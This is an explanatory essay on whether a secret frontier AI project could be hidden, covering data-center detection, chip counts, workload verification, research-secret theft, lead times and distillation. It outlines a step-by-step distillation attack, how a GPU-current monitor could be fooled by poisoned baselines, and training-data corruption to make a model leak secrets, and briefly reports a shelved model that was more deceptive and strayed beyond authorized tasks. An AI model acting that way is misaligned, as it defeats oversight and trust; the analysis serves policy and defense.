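Small underwater data centers already exist. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off the Orkney Islands in Scotland for two years. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. China's Highlander is now the only company running such sites commercially. Its newest facility, near Shanghai, is partly above the water and was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026. A training run on 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts.

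Teague and colleagues think powering and cooling a sealed capsule on the seabed would be manageable. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging and replugging a connector, which nobody can do inside the capsule. The operator would need a great deal of spare equipment and would still lose time.

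An underwater computing site could be hard to find once it was running. Satellites probably couldn't detect the water it warmed, except in shallow, calm seas. Underwater microphones would work slightly better, but listeners might not be able to tell what was making the noise. Building the site would be easier to notice. Making its capsules takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do. The world also has only about 60 cable-laying ships, and outsiders can track their movements.

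The study concludes that only a rich state willing to accept heavy costs and delays could do this, and that such a state would more likely build underground or disguise an industrial site on land. Its findings on repairs also apply to some extent to other hidden sites, because technicians have to come and go and replacement parts have to arrive.

### Counting the chips

Instead of searching for buildings, a rival or an inspector could count the chips that factories have made and ask where they all went. *How to Catch a GPU* does this with data from Epoch AI's chip database:

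| | Millions of chips |
|---|---|
| Made worldwide | 20.2 |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 |
| Not traced to a particular company | 4.5 |
| Of those, attributed to China | 1.1 |
| Of those, with other or unknown owners | 3.4 |

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s would have nearly as much capacity as Colossus 2, but the limit is generous because many of the missing chips probably belong to universities and small companies that have no reason to hide them.

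The paper calls these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. In a separate study of smuggling, Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents were roughly 3% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million.

Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't reveal which building it is in. Published figures conflict on the share of chips that Epoch AI's map covers. Koopmanschap and Barten give 15%. Epoch estimates that the map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch's figure is more recent, and the group has been adding sites outside the United States, which probably explains some of the difference.

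Even at 46% coverage, the best public map is missing more than half of the world's AI computing. Most of the missing computing is probably not secret, because the group looks for the largest sites first, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has had less time to search other countries. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarized a proposed treaty on AI for the Effective Altruism Forum, write that about 99% of the computing that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare to each other. That would make a treaty easier to check, but only if governments want to declare them.

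Many chips can go missing even when a government is trying to stop smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, most likely 660,000. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 of these. The rest is an estimate of what investigators missed, so the true figure could be far from 660,000.

Chip makers could keep better track of their chips. Nvidia plans to check the location of chips at specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, though it has given no start date. Such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be accurate enough to show that a chip is in the wrong country, but not to identify the building it is in.

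Chip counts are also less useful for detecting a secret American government project than for detecting smuggling. The largest American technology companies already own millions of chips, all of them counted as traced. If one of these companies used its existing chips for secret government work, the totals wouldn't change.

### How large a secret project would have to be

A single training run can be surprisingly small. Suppose a project trains a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision long used for training, and a well-run project might get 40% of that.

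1. One chip performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
2. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations during the run.
3. The project needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹), or about 29,000 chips.
4. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including servers, networking and cooling, the site uses about 38 megawatts.

The power figure depends on what the estimate includes. Koopmanschap and Barten's 1 kilowatt per chip would give 29 megawatts, and the underwater study's 1.5 kilowatts would give 43 megawatts. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast. At the same 40% utilization, a run would then need half as many chips, about 14,500, and half the power, about 19 megawatts.

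All of these are above 10 megawatts, so outsiders could probably find the site if nobody hid it. But they are well below 100 megawatts, in the range where Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site. At the group's estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt, a 38-megawatt site would cost about $1.1 billion, a sixth of what the Air Force spent on the F-117 program, without adjusting for inflation.

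A training run of this size is enough to produce a very good model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of them had advanced the frontier.

That doesn't mean Anthropic could have made them with 29,000 chips. Before a developer can train such a model, its researchers have to find out what works by running many smaller experiments, most of which lead nowhere. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 66% of its computing for research to make its models more capable. The example is only an illustration, but it fits Kaplan's statement that computing remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

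Serving customers also takes a lot of computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for its current AI use. Only about 128,000 of those are for training and research, and the rest answer users' requests. The estimate rises to 2.8 million after allowing for chips that are idle, in transit or in reserve.

A secret project wouldn't have to serve the public, so it could do without most of that. But a cluster of 128,000 H100s would still use about 170 megawatts, more than four times the power of the single run in the example, and would exceed the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult to hide. A project that started from a finished commercial model could use less, since it wouldn't have to repeat the research behind that model, but it would then depend on other people's research for its next model too.

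The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down and open their research to each other. The agreement would fail if either country could still build superintelligence in secret. In work accompanying *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo's forecasting group tried to estimate how far a smaller secret project would fall behind. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group concluded a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones.

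The argument depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) estimates that once AI does most of the research, a tenfold cut in computing would make progress about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. At that rate, a covert project with a tenth of its rival's chips would need about six years to match one year of the rival's progress.

Larsen calls the group's model of covert projects a best guess and says members had different intuitions about it. The largest uncertainty is how fast better software is already improving AI. Larsen also wants more research on preventing weight theft and on how much a project could gain from distillation, since a covert project that copied a rival's model could avoid much of the computing.

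These estimates assume that a country is cheating on a treaty while inspectors search for its hidden site and every other large site is monitored. No such treaty exists today. An American government project could use as many chips as Congress would pay for, so it wouldn't have to be small. But a site with more chips would be easier to find.

### What the chips are doing

Even a perfect map of the world's data centers wouldn't show a rival who is using each site or whether it is running AI. Epoch AI often can't tell who is using a site it has measured, because AI companies rent chips from cloud companies under agreements that are often secret. High power use doesn't prove that a site is running AI, because cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady supply of electricity. The US government has counted 137 of these mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts.

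A satellite can't distinguish a data center that is training a military model from one that is training a chatbot or answering customers' questions. Inspectors with access to the machines could at least tell training from other work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil to record the current flowing to a chip while it was idle and while it was running a finished model, and used those recordings to teach a program what permitted work looked like. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of current recorded during training, even when Kimpson had disguised the training in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

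The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is too little data to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held for a separate monitor on each of 100,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 270,000 false alarms a day. The method also depends on the initial recordings containing only permitted work. An operator who secretly trained a model while inspectors made those recordings could cause the program to treat training as permitted work, with no sign that anything was wrong.

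David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not an expert in the field, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that verification tools aren't ready for use. Until they are, governments that wanted to pause training would probably have to shut down data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off.

A classified project would not let a foreign inspector clip a coil around its cables, so a rival would have to break into its network or find an insider willing to talk to learn what its chips were computing.

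## Whether the people and their ideas can be kept in

An insider can reveal much more than what a building's chips are computing. Researchers at a frontier lab know which training methods worked, which failed and what the company plans to try next, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. A secret project would have to keep these people from leaving or limit how much each of them learns.

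### Who works at the labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ thousands of people, many of whom don't stay long. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, published the share of new employees who were still at each company two years after joining:

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
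| Meta | 64% |

Many who leave go to a direct competitor. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse.

Turnover on the Manhattan Project was much higher than at AI labs, but a man who had poured concrete at Hanford couldn't tell anyone how to make plutonium. A researcher who leaves OpenAI may know how it trained its latest model.

Many of the researchers are also foreign. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. MacroPolo recorded where people studied, not their citizenship. Most of the foreign researchers seem to settle. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019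 and found 87 still doing so in 2025.

Governments can give security clearances to very large workforces. In 2019 about four million people were eligible for access to American classified information. But clearance normally requires citizenship, which would rule out many leading AI researchers.

Engineers with security clearances change jobs too, but their duty to keep classified information secret lasts for life, and they can go to prison for breaking it. AI researchers are mostly bound by contracts. California, where many of the labs are, doesn't enforce agreements that bar people from working for a competitor, although trade-secret law still forbids them to take confidential information with them. Britain is stricter, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to agreements that kept them from joining a rival for up to a year, on full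 pay. AI changes so fast that much of what they know may be out of date by then.

China has reportedly tried to keep its researchers at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain them to gain leverage over China. The next month The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted foreign travel for some employees and that its parent company was holding their passports. Both stories rely on unnamed sources, and the Journal described the instruction as guidance, not an outright ban.

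Such limits make it harder for foreign companies to recruit people or question them at conferences, but they don't stop spies inside China or conversations online. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so anyone abroad can read about them without hiring its staff.

### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), works out what it would take to protect a lab's know-how. The study covers methods used in the main training run, such as a new model design or a better way to clean data; cheaper methods that improve a model afterwards; and ways to make a finished model run faster or give better answers.

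These insights are valuable. From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months, or by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Developers also increased the computing they used for training about fivefold each year. Together, the two trends had roughly the effect of a 14-fold annual increase in computing.

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but a training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memory of the people who developed it. A thief could copy the code, photograph the document or get one of the developers to reveal the recipe in conversation.

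A thief who copies a model's weights has to move a lot of data without anyone noticing, but even the most valuable ideas can be easy to leak. The main idea behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

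A stolen training method can also stay useful longer than stolen weights, because a thief with enough chips can apply it to every later model.

### Forty-four ways to steal an insight

RAND consulted 20 experts for the study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually and reviewed published cases of theft. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for attackers of different abilities and how well defenses would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where their proposed defenses were too weak or too strict.

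The panel included four security engineers, four heads of security and three specialists in human spying, but only one AI researcher. So it was probably better at judging the attacks than at judging how much the defenses would slow research.

The study lists 44 methods of attack. RAND had already identified 38 of them in its 2024 study of model weights. The other six are specific to insights:

- drawing out an employee in a conversation that seems innocent
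- getting information from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- corrupting training data so that a model later gives away secrets

Most of these methods would be nearly useless for stealing weights, because a microphone can't pick up hundreds of gigabytes. But even strange methods could capture a short idea. In 2014, researchers at MIT recovered understandable speech from high-speed video of objects, including a bag of chips, that vibrated slightly from the sound.

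The experts worried most about people. Employees can give away secrets in casual conversation or a conference talk without realizing they are sensitive. The panel also thought that an amateur with $1,000 could carry out some attacks, including ones that use exposed passwords or information from former employees, because these depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

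An internal AI coding assistant that can read most of a company's code might also show restricted material to an employee who isn't supposed to see it. A project that hands much of its research to AI would therefore have to compartmentalize the AI's access as well as its employees'.

The study defines five levels of protection. Each one adds to the level before it and is meant to stop a stronger attacker:

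| Level | Attacker | Some of the added protections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Basic monitoring of computers and networks |
| 2 | A skilled hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Encrypted devices, security training, sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, software that watches for unusual behavior by staff, no personal devices |
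| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's support | Networks cut off from outside, shielded rooms, limits on travel |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, $1 billion and a leading state's support | Cleared staff, isolated facilities, no remote work |

Many AI developers may already meet the first two levels, which are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 resembles what security-conscious defense contractors do. Levels 4 and 5 might require government help.

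A company could protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at only level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights. That would spare most of its researchers the strictest rules, but it would leave the training methods open to theft by any serious intelligence service.

### What the top two levels would do to daily work

At level 4, a researcher would pass a biometric check to enter the most sensitive areas and leave outside devices at the door. There would be no wireless internet, and the network for sensitive work would have no outside connection. Researchers could not use coding assistants that run on another company's servers, though a frontier lab could run its own model on site. Opening the most sensitive material would take at least two people. Guards would screen staff on the way out.

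The rules would extend to employees' lives outside work. Staff would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and let the company review what they publish, including on social media. They could work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. The company would also require them to take vacations, partly because a colleague who fills in may notice something wrong.

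Managers might also plant slightly different false information in each group so that they could trace a leak to its source. Software would prevent even an administrator in one compartment from opening files in another. A spy who got a job at the lab would then learn about only one area of research.

Life under Level 5 would be close to life at Los Alamos, with housing on site and limits on travel. Staff would need security clearances or an equivalent check, and nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Each compartment might buy its equipment through separate suppliers, in case a foreign government had tampered with one of them. Managers would make no exceptions, even during a breakdown. Even with these measures, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the top operations by the most capable states.

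The ban on belonging to two compartments may do the most harm to research. A new way of preparing data can change which training method works best, so someone has to know about both. Groves relaxed his own rules at Los Alamos for a similar reason. An AI project could let a few senior people see everything, but foreign intelligence services would then concentrate on them.

The experts disagreed about how much of this security is worthwhile. Some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most from intelligence thought these were essential against a hostile state. Both groups largely accepted that strict security works better and costs more, so they were mainly arguing about how much the secrets are worth.

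A secure site could be worth building for a project that expected to stay ahead for a long time. Many of the project's early insights would be out of date by the time the site was ready, but the site would protect each new one as researchers found it.

### The theft at Google

The Google engineer whose indictment Aschenbrenner cited was Linwei Ding. He joined the company in May 2019 and began taking confidential files about three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to hire him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages, which prosecutors said covered the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large AI models. Some allegedly contained chip designs.

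In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

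Each of the remaining counts carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding received one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

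Noshir Gowadia got 32 years in prison for selling stealth secrets to China and others. His case differs from Ding's in many ways, including what each man sold and to whom, but part of the difference is that Gowadia's information was classified. Classifying AI research would give prosecutors stronger laws and might frighten off people like Ding. It would do less to deter someone who had already decided to work for a foreign government.

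If a thief as disorganized as Ding could take thousands of pages from Google, a careful one could probably take more. His case isn't evidence of how often that happens, because investigators are more likely to catch careless thieves. A researcher who explained a training method to a friend over dinner would also leave almost none of the trial evidence that Ding left by copying files.

### What a published result gives away

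Today's language models grew out of open research. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and every competitor could use it. OpenAI stopped following this practice when it withheld the methods behind GPT-4 in 2023. Google DeepMind followed in part. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had tightened its reviews of new papers and was holding back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months.

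American labs still publish a lot, including test results for new models, safety research and some technical methods, but they tend to leave out the details of how they trained their best models. Several Chinese developers disclose more. DeepSeek, for example, published the weights of R1 and a paper on how it trained the model. A ban on publishing makes it harder to recruit, because many researchers build their reputations on papers.

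According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, outsiders can sometimes work out part of a released model's design from its test scores, its answers or how quickly it responds, even if the company publishes no methods. Other ideas, such as a small change to the training process, may leave no visible sign.

The idea behind reasoning models, for example, was easy to spot. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning from users, but it announced that the model improved with more time to think and with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Competitors then knew that the approach worked and roughly what to try. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days after o1-preview.

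Knowing that something is possible saves a rival from spending years on approaches that don't work. The young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had this advantage. A government project could avoid revealing what is possible by never releasing its models or announcing its results.

### How long a lead lasts

One way to measure an AI lead is to see how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from each open-weight model's release to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines several tests.

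| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. By then it was 93 days behind, including the 29 days since its release.

How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on what the tests measure. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on measurements by the British government's AISI, puts the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

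The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open models may be preparing for the public tests, deliberately or not, which would make their models look better than they are. Raschka's figure of three months could therefore be too low.

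These figures also leave out the time between the end of a closed model's training and its release, which was about seven months for GPT-4. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab held a model back for three months and an open model matched it three months after release, the lab would have been six months ahead. A secret project that never released anything could use all of that time.

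A three-month gap doesn't mean that rivals learn a lab's secrets in three months. They can catch up in several ways:

- An employee or a spy may give them the method.
- They may copy a model's abilities through distillation, without learning how its developer trained it.
- They may find the same method themselves, or a different one that works as well.

In the last two cases, the original secret is still safe but no longer worth much. Test scores show that a rival has caught up, but not how. RAND attributes DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models, so a single company may catch up in several of these ways at once.

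The number of chips a rival has also affects how far behind it is. A rival that knew every method but had fewer chips could still be months behind, and one with more chips could make up for worse methods. Amazon has plenty of chips and can hire people from the leading American labs, yet Ergo was further behind than Moonshot AI's models, so access to former employees who share what they know clearly isn't enough to catch up quickly.

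### What codebreakers kept secret

Cryptography offers a better test, because secret and public researchers worked on the same problems for decades and historians now know many of the dates. The public researchers sometimes caught up within a few years, but in one case they took about sixteen.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in 1970 that they could do without one. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the result, n. The sender turns the message into a number m and calculates

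c = mᵉ mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n, and e is another published number. Anyone who knows the primes p and q can easily turn c back into m, but someone who knows only n would first have to find them, which takes far too long if they are large enough. Cocks used the special case in which e equals n.

GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997. By then the same ideas had been in public use for about two decades, because American researchers had found them independently:

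| Idea | Secret discovery | Public discovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| A practical method using prime numbers | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | Under 4 years |
| A way to agree on a secret key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Under 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

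Differential cryptanalysis is a way to break codes. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the coded versions differ. If some differences turn up more often than chance would predict, they give clues to the key.

IBM's engineers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 to protect unclassified data. The National Security Agency already knew about the method. IBM chose the cipher's internal tables to resist it and agreed with the agency to keep the reasons secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that disclosure would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and weakened the United States' advantage in cryptography.

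A product can be public for years without revealing the idea behind it. Anyone could read the tables in the DES cipher, and outside experts could see that they weren't random. Some suspected that the NSA had weakened the cipher on purpose. But they couldn't work out why the tables were designed that way until 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well.

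The main difference was probably how many outsiders were working on each problem. Computer networks were spreading, and strangers would obviously need a way to communicate securely. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman were working on this at Stanford, and Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had started on it independently. The mathematics Cocks used was also familiar to any number theorist. By contrast, few people outside governments knew much about breaking modern ciphers in the early 1970s, and they had little to practice on until DES came out.

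These cases may make secrecy look weaker than it is. They are famous because an outsider rediscovered the idea or a government admitted to it. If GCHQ or the National Security Agency has a method that nobody else has found, it can't appear in the table.

Most AI research today looks more like public-key encryption. Thousands of people at competing companies and universities work on the same problems and share a large body of published work. If one lab finds a better training method and hides it, another will probably find it or an equivalent before long.

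Some insights may stay secret longer because they show up only in very large training runs, and few organizations can afford the chips for those. If the leading American companies merged into one project, as Aschenbrenner expects, even fewer groups could find them. But Chinese labs would still be looking, and how soon they succeeded would depend partly on how many chips they had.

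## Whether a commercial industry can be taken behind closed doors

AI companies disclose a lot about their work, so rivals can learn about it without hiring their researchers or rediscovering their methods. The companies have to show customers what their models can do, tell investors what they spend, and give recruits some idea of what they would be working on. Lockheed had to do none of this with the F-117, because the Air Force was its only customer. A government that wanted to hide frontier AI would have to replace the money from customers and investors, or keep them paying while telling them less.

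### What a company tells investors and customers

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on the Nasdaq stock exchange. An American company that does this has to publish its finances, plans and main risks, so anyone, including foreign intelligence services, can read Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a booming business whose commitments are also growing fast.

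*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic also told investors in the filing that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to competitors if it can't. In an amended filing on November 10, the company disclosed that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A foreign analyst could learn from this roughly how much computing Anthropic will have and where its research is heading, but not how it trains a model.

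Anthropic can't easily stop talking about its models, because it needs revenue from customers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has to pay for computing whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time. To keep them, it has to release good models and advertise how good they are.

A listed company can still keep some information from its shareholders. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a loss of about $950 million on a classified aeronautics program without saying what it was building. But that program was a small part of a large business, whereas investors in an AI company would want to know why its main product was no longer on sale.

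The law requires some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, places its strictest requirements on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The act also protects employees who report dangers.

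The state law lets developers black out trade secrets and anything that would harm national security. It may also miss many strong models, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below its threshold for the number of operations used in training. A state law generally wouldn't apply to a federal laboratory, so developers' duties under it would end if the work moved into government.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

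A company that sells access to a model also sells material for training a competitor, because customers can save the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how a rival developer uses them:

1. It opens accounts, or goes through a reseller if the model isn't on sale in its country.
2. It picks a skill, such as coding, and sends many thousands of prompts that call for it.
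3. It saves the answers. It may also ask the model to write out the reasoning behind an answer.
4. It trains its own model on the prompts and answers.

In the last step, the software adjusts the weights of the copier's model to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the stronger model's answer, and p is the probability the copier's model gives that token. This is the same calculation as in ordinary training, with the stronger model's answers in place of text from the internet.

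The copier can also have the stronger model grade answers from the copier's own model against a scoring guide, then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes a security problem when someone distills another company's model without permission. Each request looks like ordinary work, so the developer has to look for patterns, such as hundreds of accounts sending variations of the same prompt.

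The copier still needs a good model of its own to start from. Sixteen million answers of 1,000 tokens each would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba too, in a letter reported by Reuters (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). In September it gave a much higher figure for Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

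| Accused company | When | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | More than 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

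Anthropic gave the most detailed evidence about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It says data attached to the requests led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If Anthropic is right, MiniMax revealed some of its plans to a competitor by copying from it.

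This account is detailed, but it comes from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and has asked governments to act against them. Outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the records.

Alibaba had not replied to questions from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the time it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said distillation was widely used and accused Anthropic of trying to hold China back. After several US agencies issued a joint warning in September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the ministry also accused the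 United States of a double standard, since American companies use distillation too.

Anthropic agrees that distillation is common but objects to the use of fake accounts and to access by customers it had barred. Tian's defense doesn't address either objection. Critics can also point out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026).

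American export controls don't cover this kind of copying, according to Osmonbekov (2026), so companies mostly have to stop it themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. A cut that large would have left Alibaba with between 1.5 million and 15 million of its 151 million exchanges, and the upper figure is more than MiniMax's whole campaign. About three weeks after that announcement, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still came close to the best closed models, but Moonshot could have collected the training data earlier.

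Limiting who can use a model may help more than watching for suspicious customers. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved its Fable or Mythos models, which are stronger than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in the other cases. But that case involved distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its outputs. A secret project with no outside customers would be safe from this kind of copying unless someone stole the weights or got an internal account.

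### What companies still keep to themselves

Companies can sell models and still keep secrets. The leading labs have stronger models than the ones they sell, as OpenAI did in the months before it announced GPT-4. Companies can also share confidential information with outside evaluators without publishing it.

METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Competitors learned that Anthropic was accelerating, but much less about how.

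An unreleased model's existence and faults are harder to hide. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had been more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, confirmed that it had fallen short of the company's standards, so not all of this information was leaked. Still, the public learned the name, planned release date and main defects of a model it couldn't use, though not the weights or training methods.

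A classified project could punish people for talking to reporters, which would probably reduce leaks. But its staff would be used to discussing their work and may believe that the public ought to know about a dangerous model.

### How a government could take control

Officials can't classify a company's private work, so to hide frontier AI they would first have to get control of some of it.

| Route | What the government could hide | Cost |
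|---|---|---|
| Buy access to a finished model | What it uses the model for | Small, because other customers help pay for development |
| Contract with a company for a restricted model | The weights, performance and methods, and perhaps the model's existence | The training and research, plus lost sales if the company can't offer the model to anyone else |
| Compel a company to do the work | The same as under a contract, unless the company fights it publicly | Similar, plus legal and political costs |
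| Put a secrecy order on an invention | One invention in a patent application | Very little, apart from possible compensation |
| Build a state laboratory | Nearly everything inside it | About $30 billion for each gigawatt of data center, plus staff and running costs |

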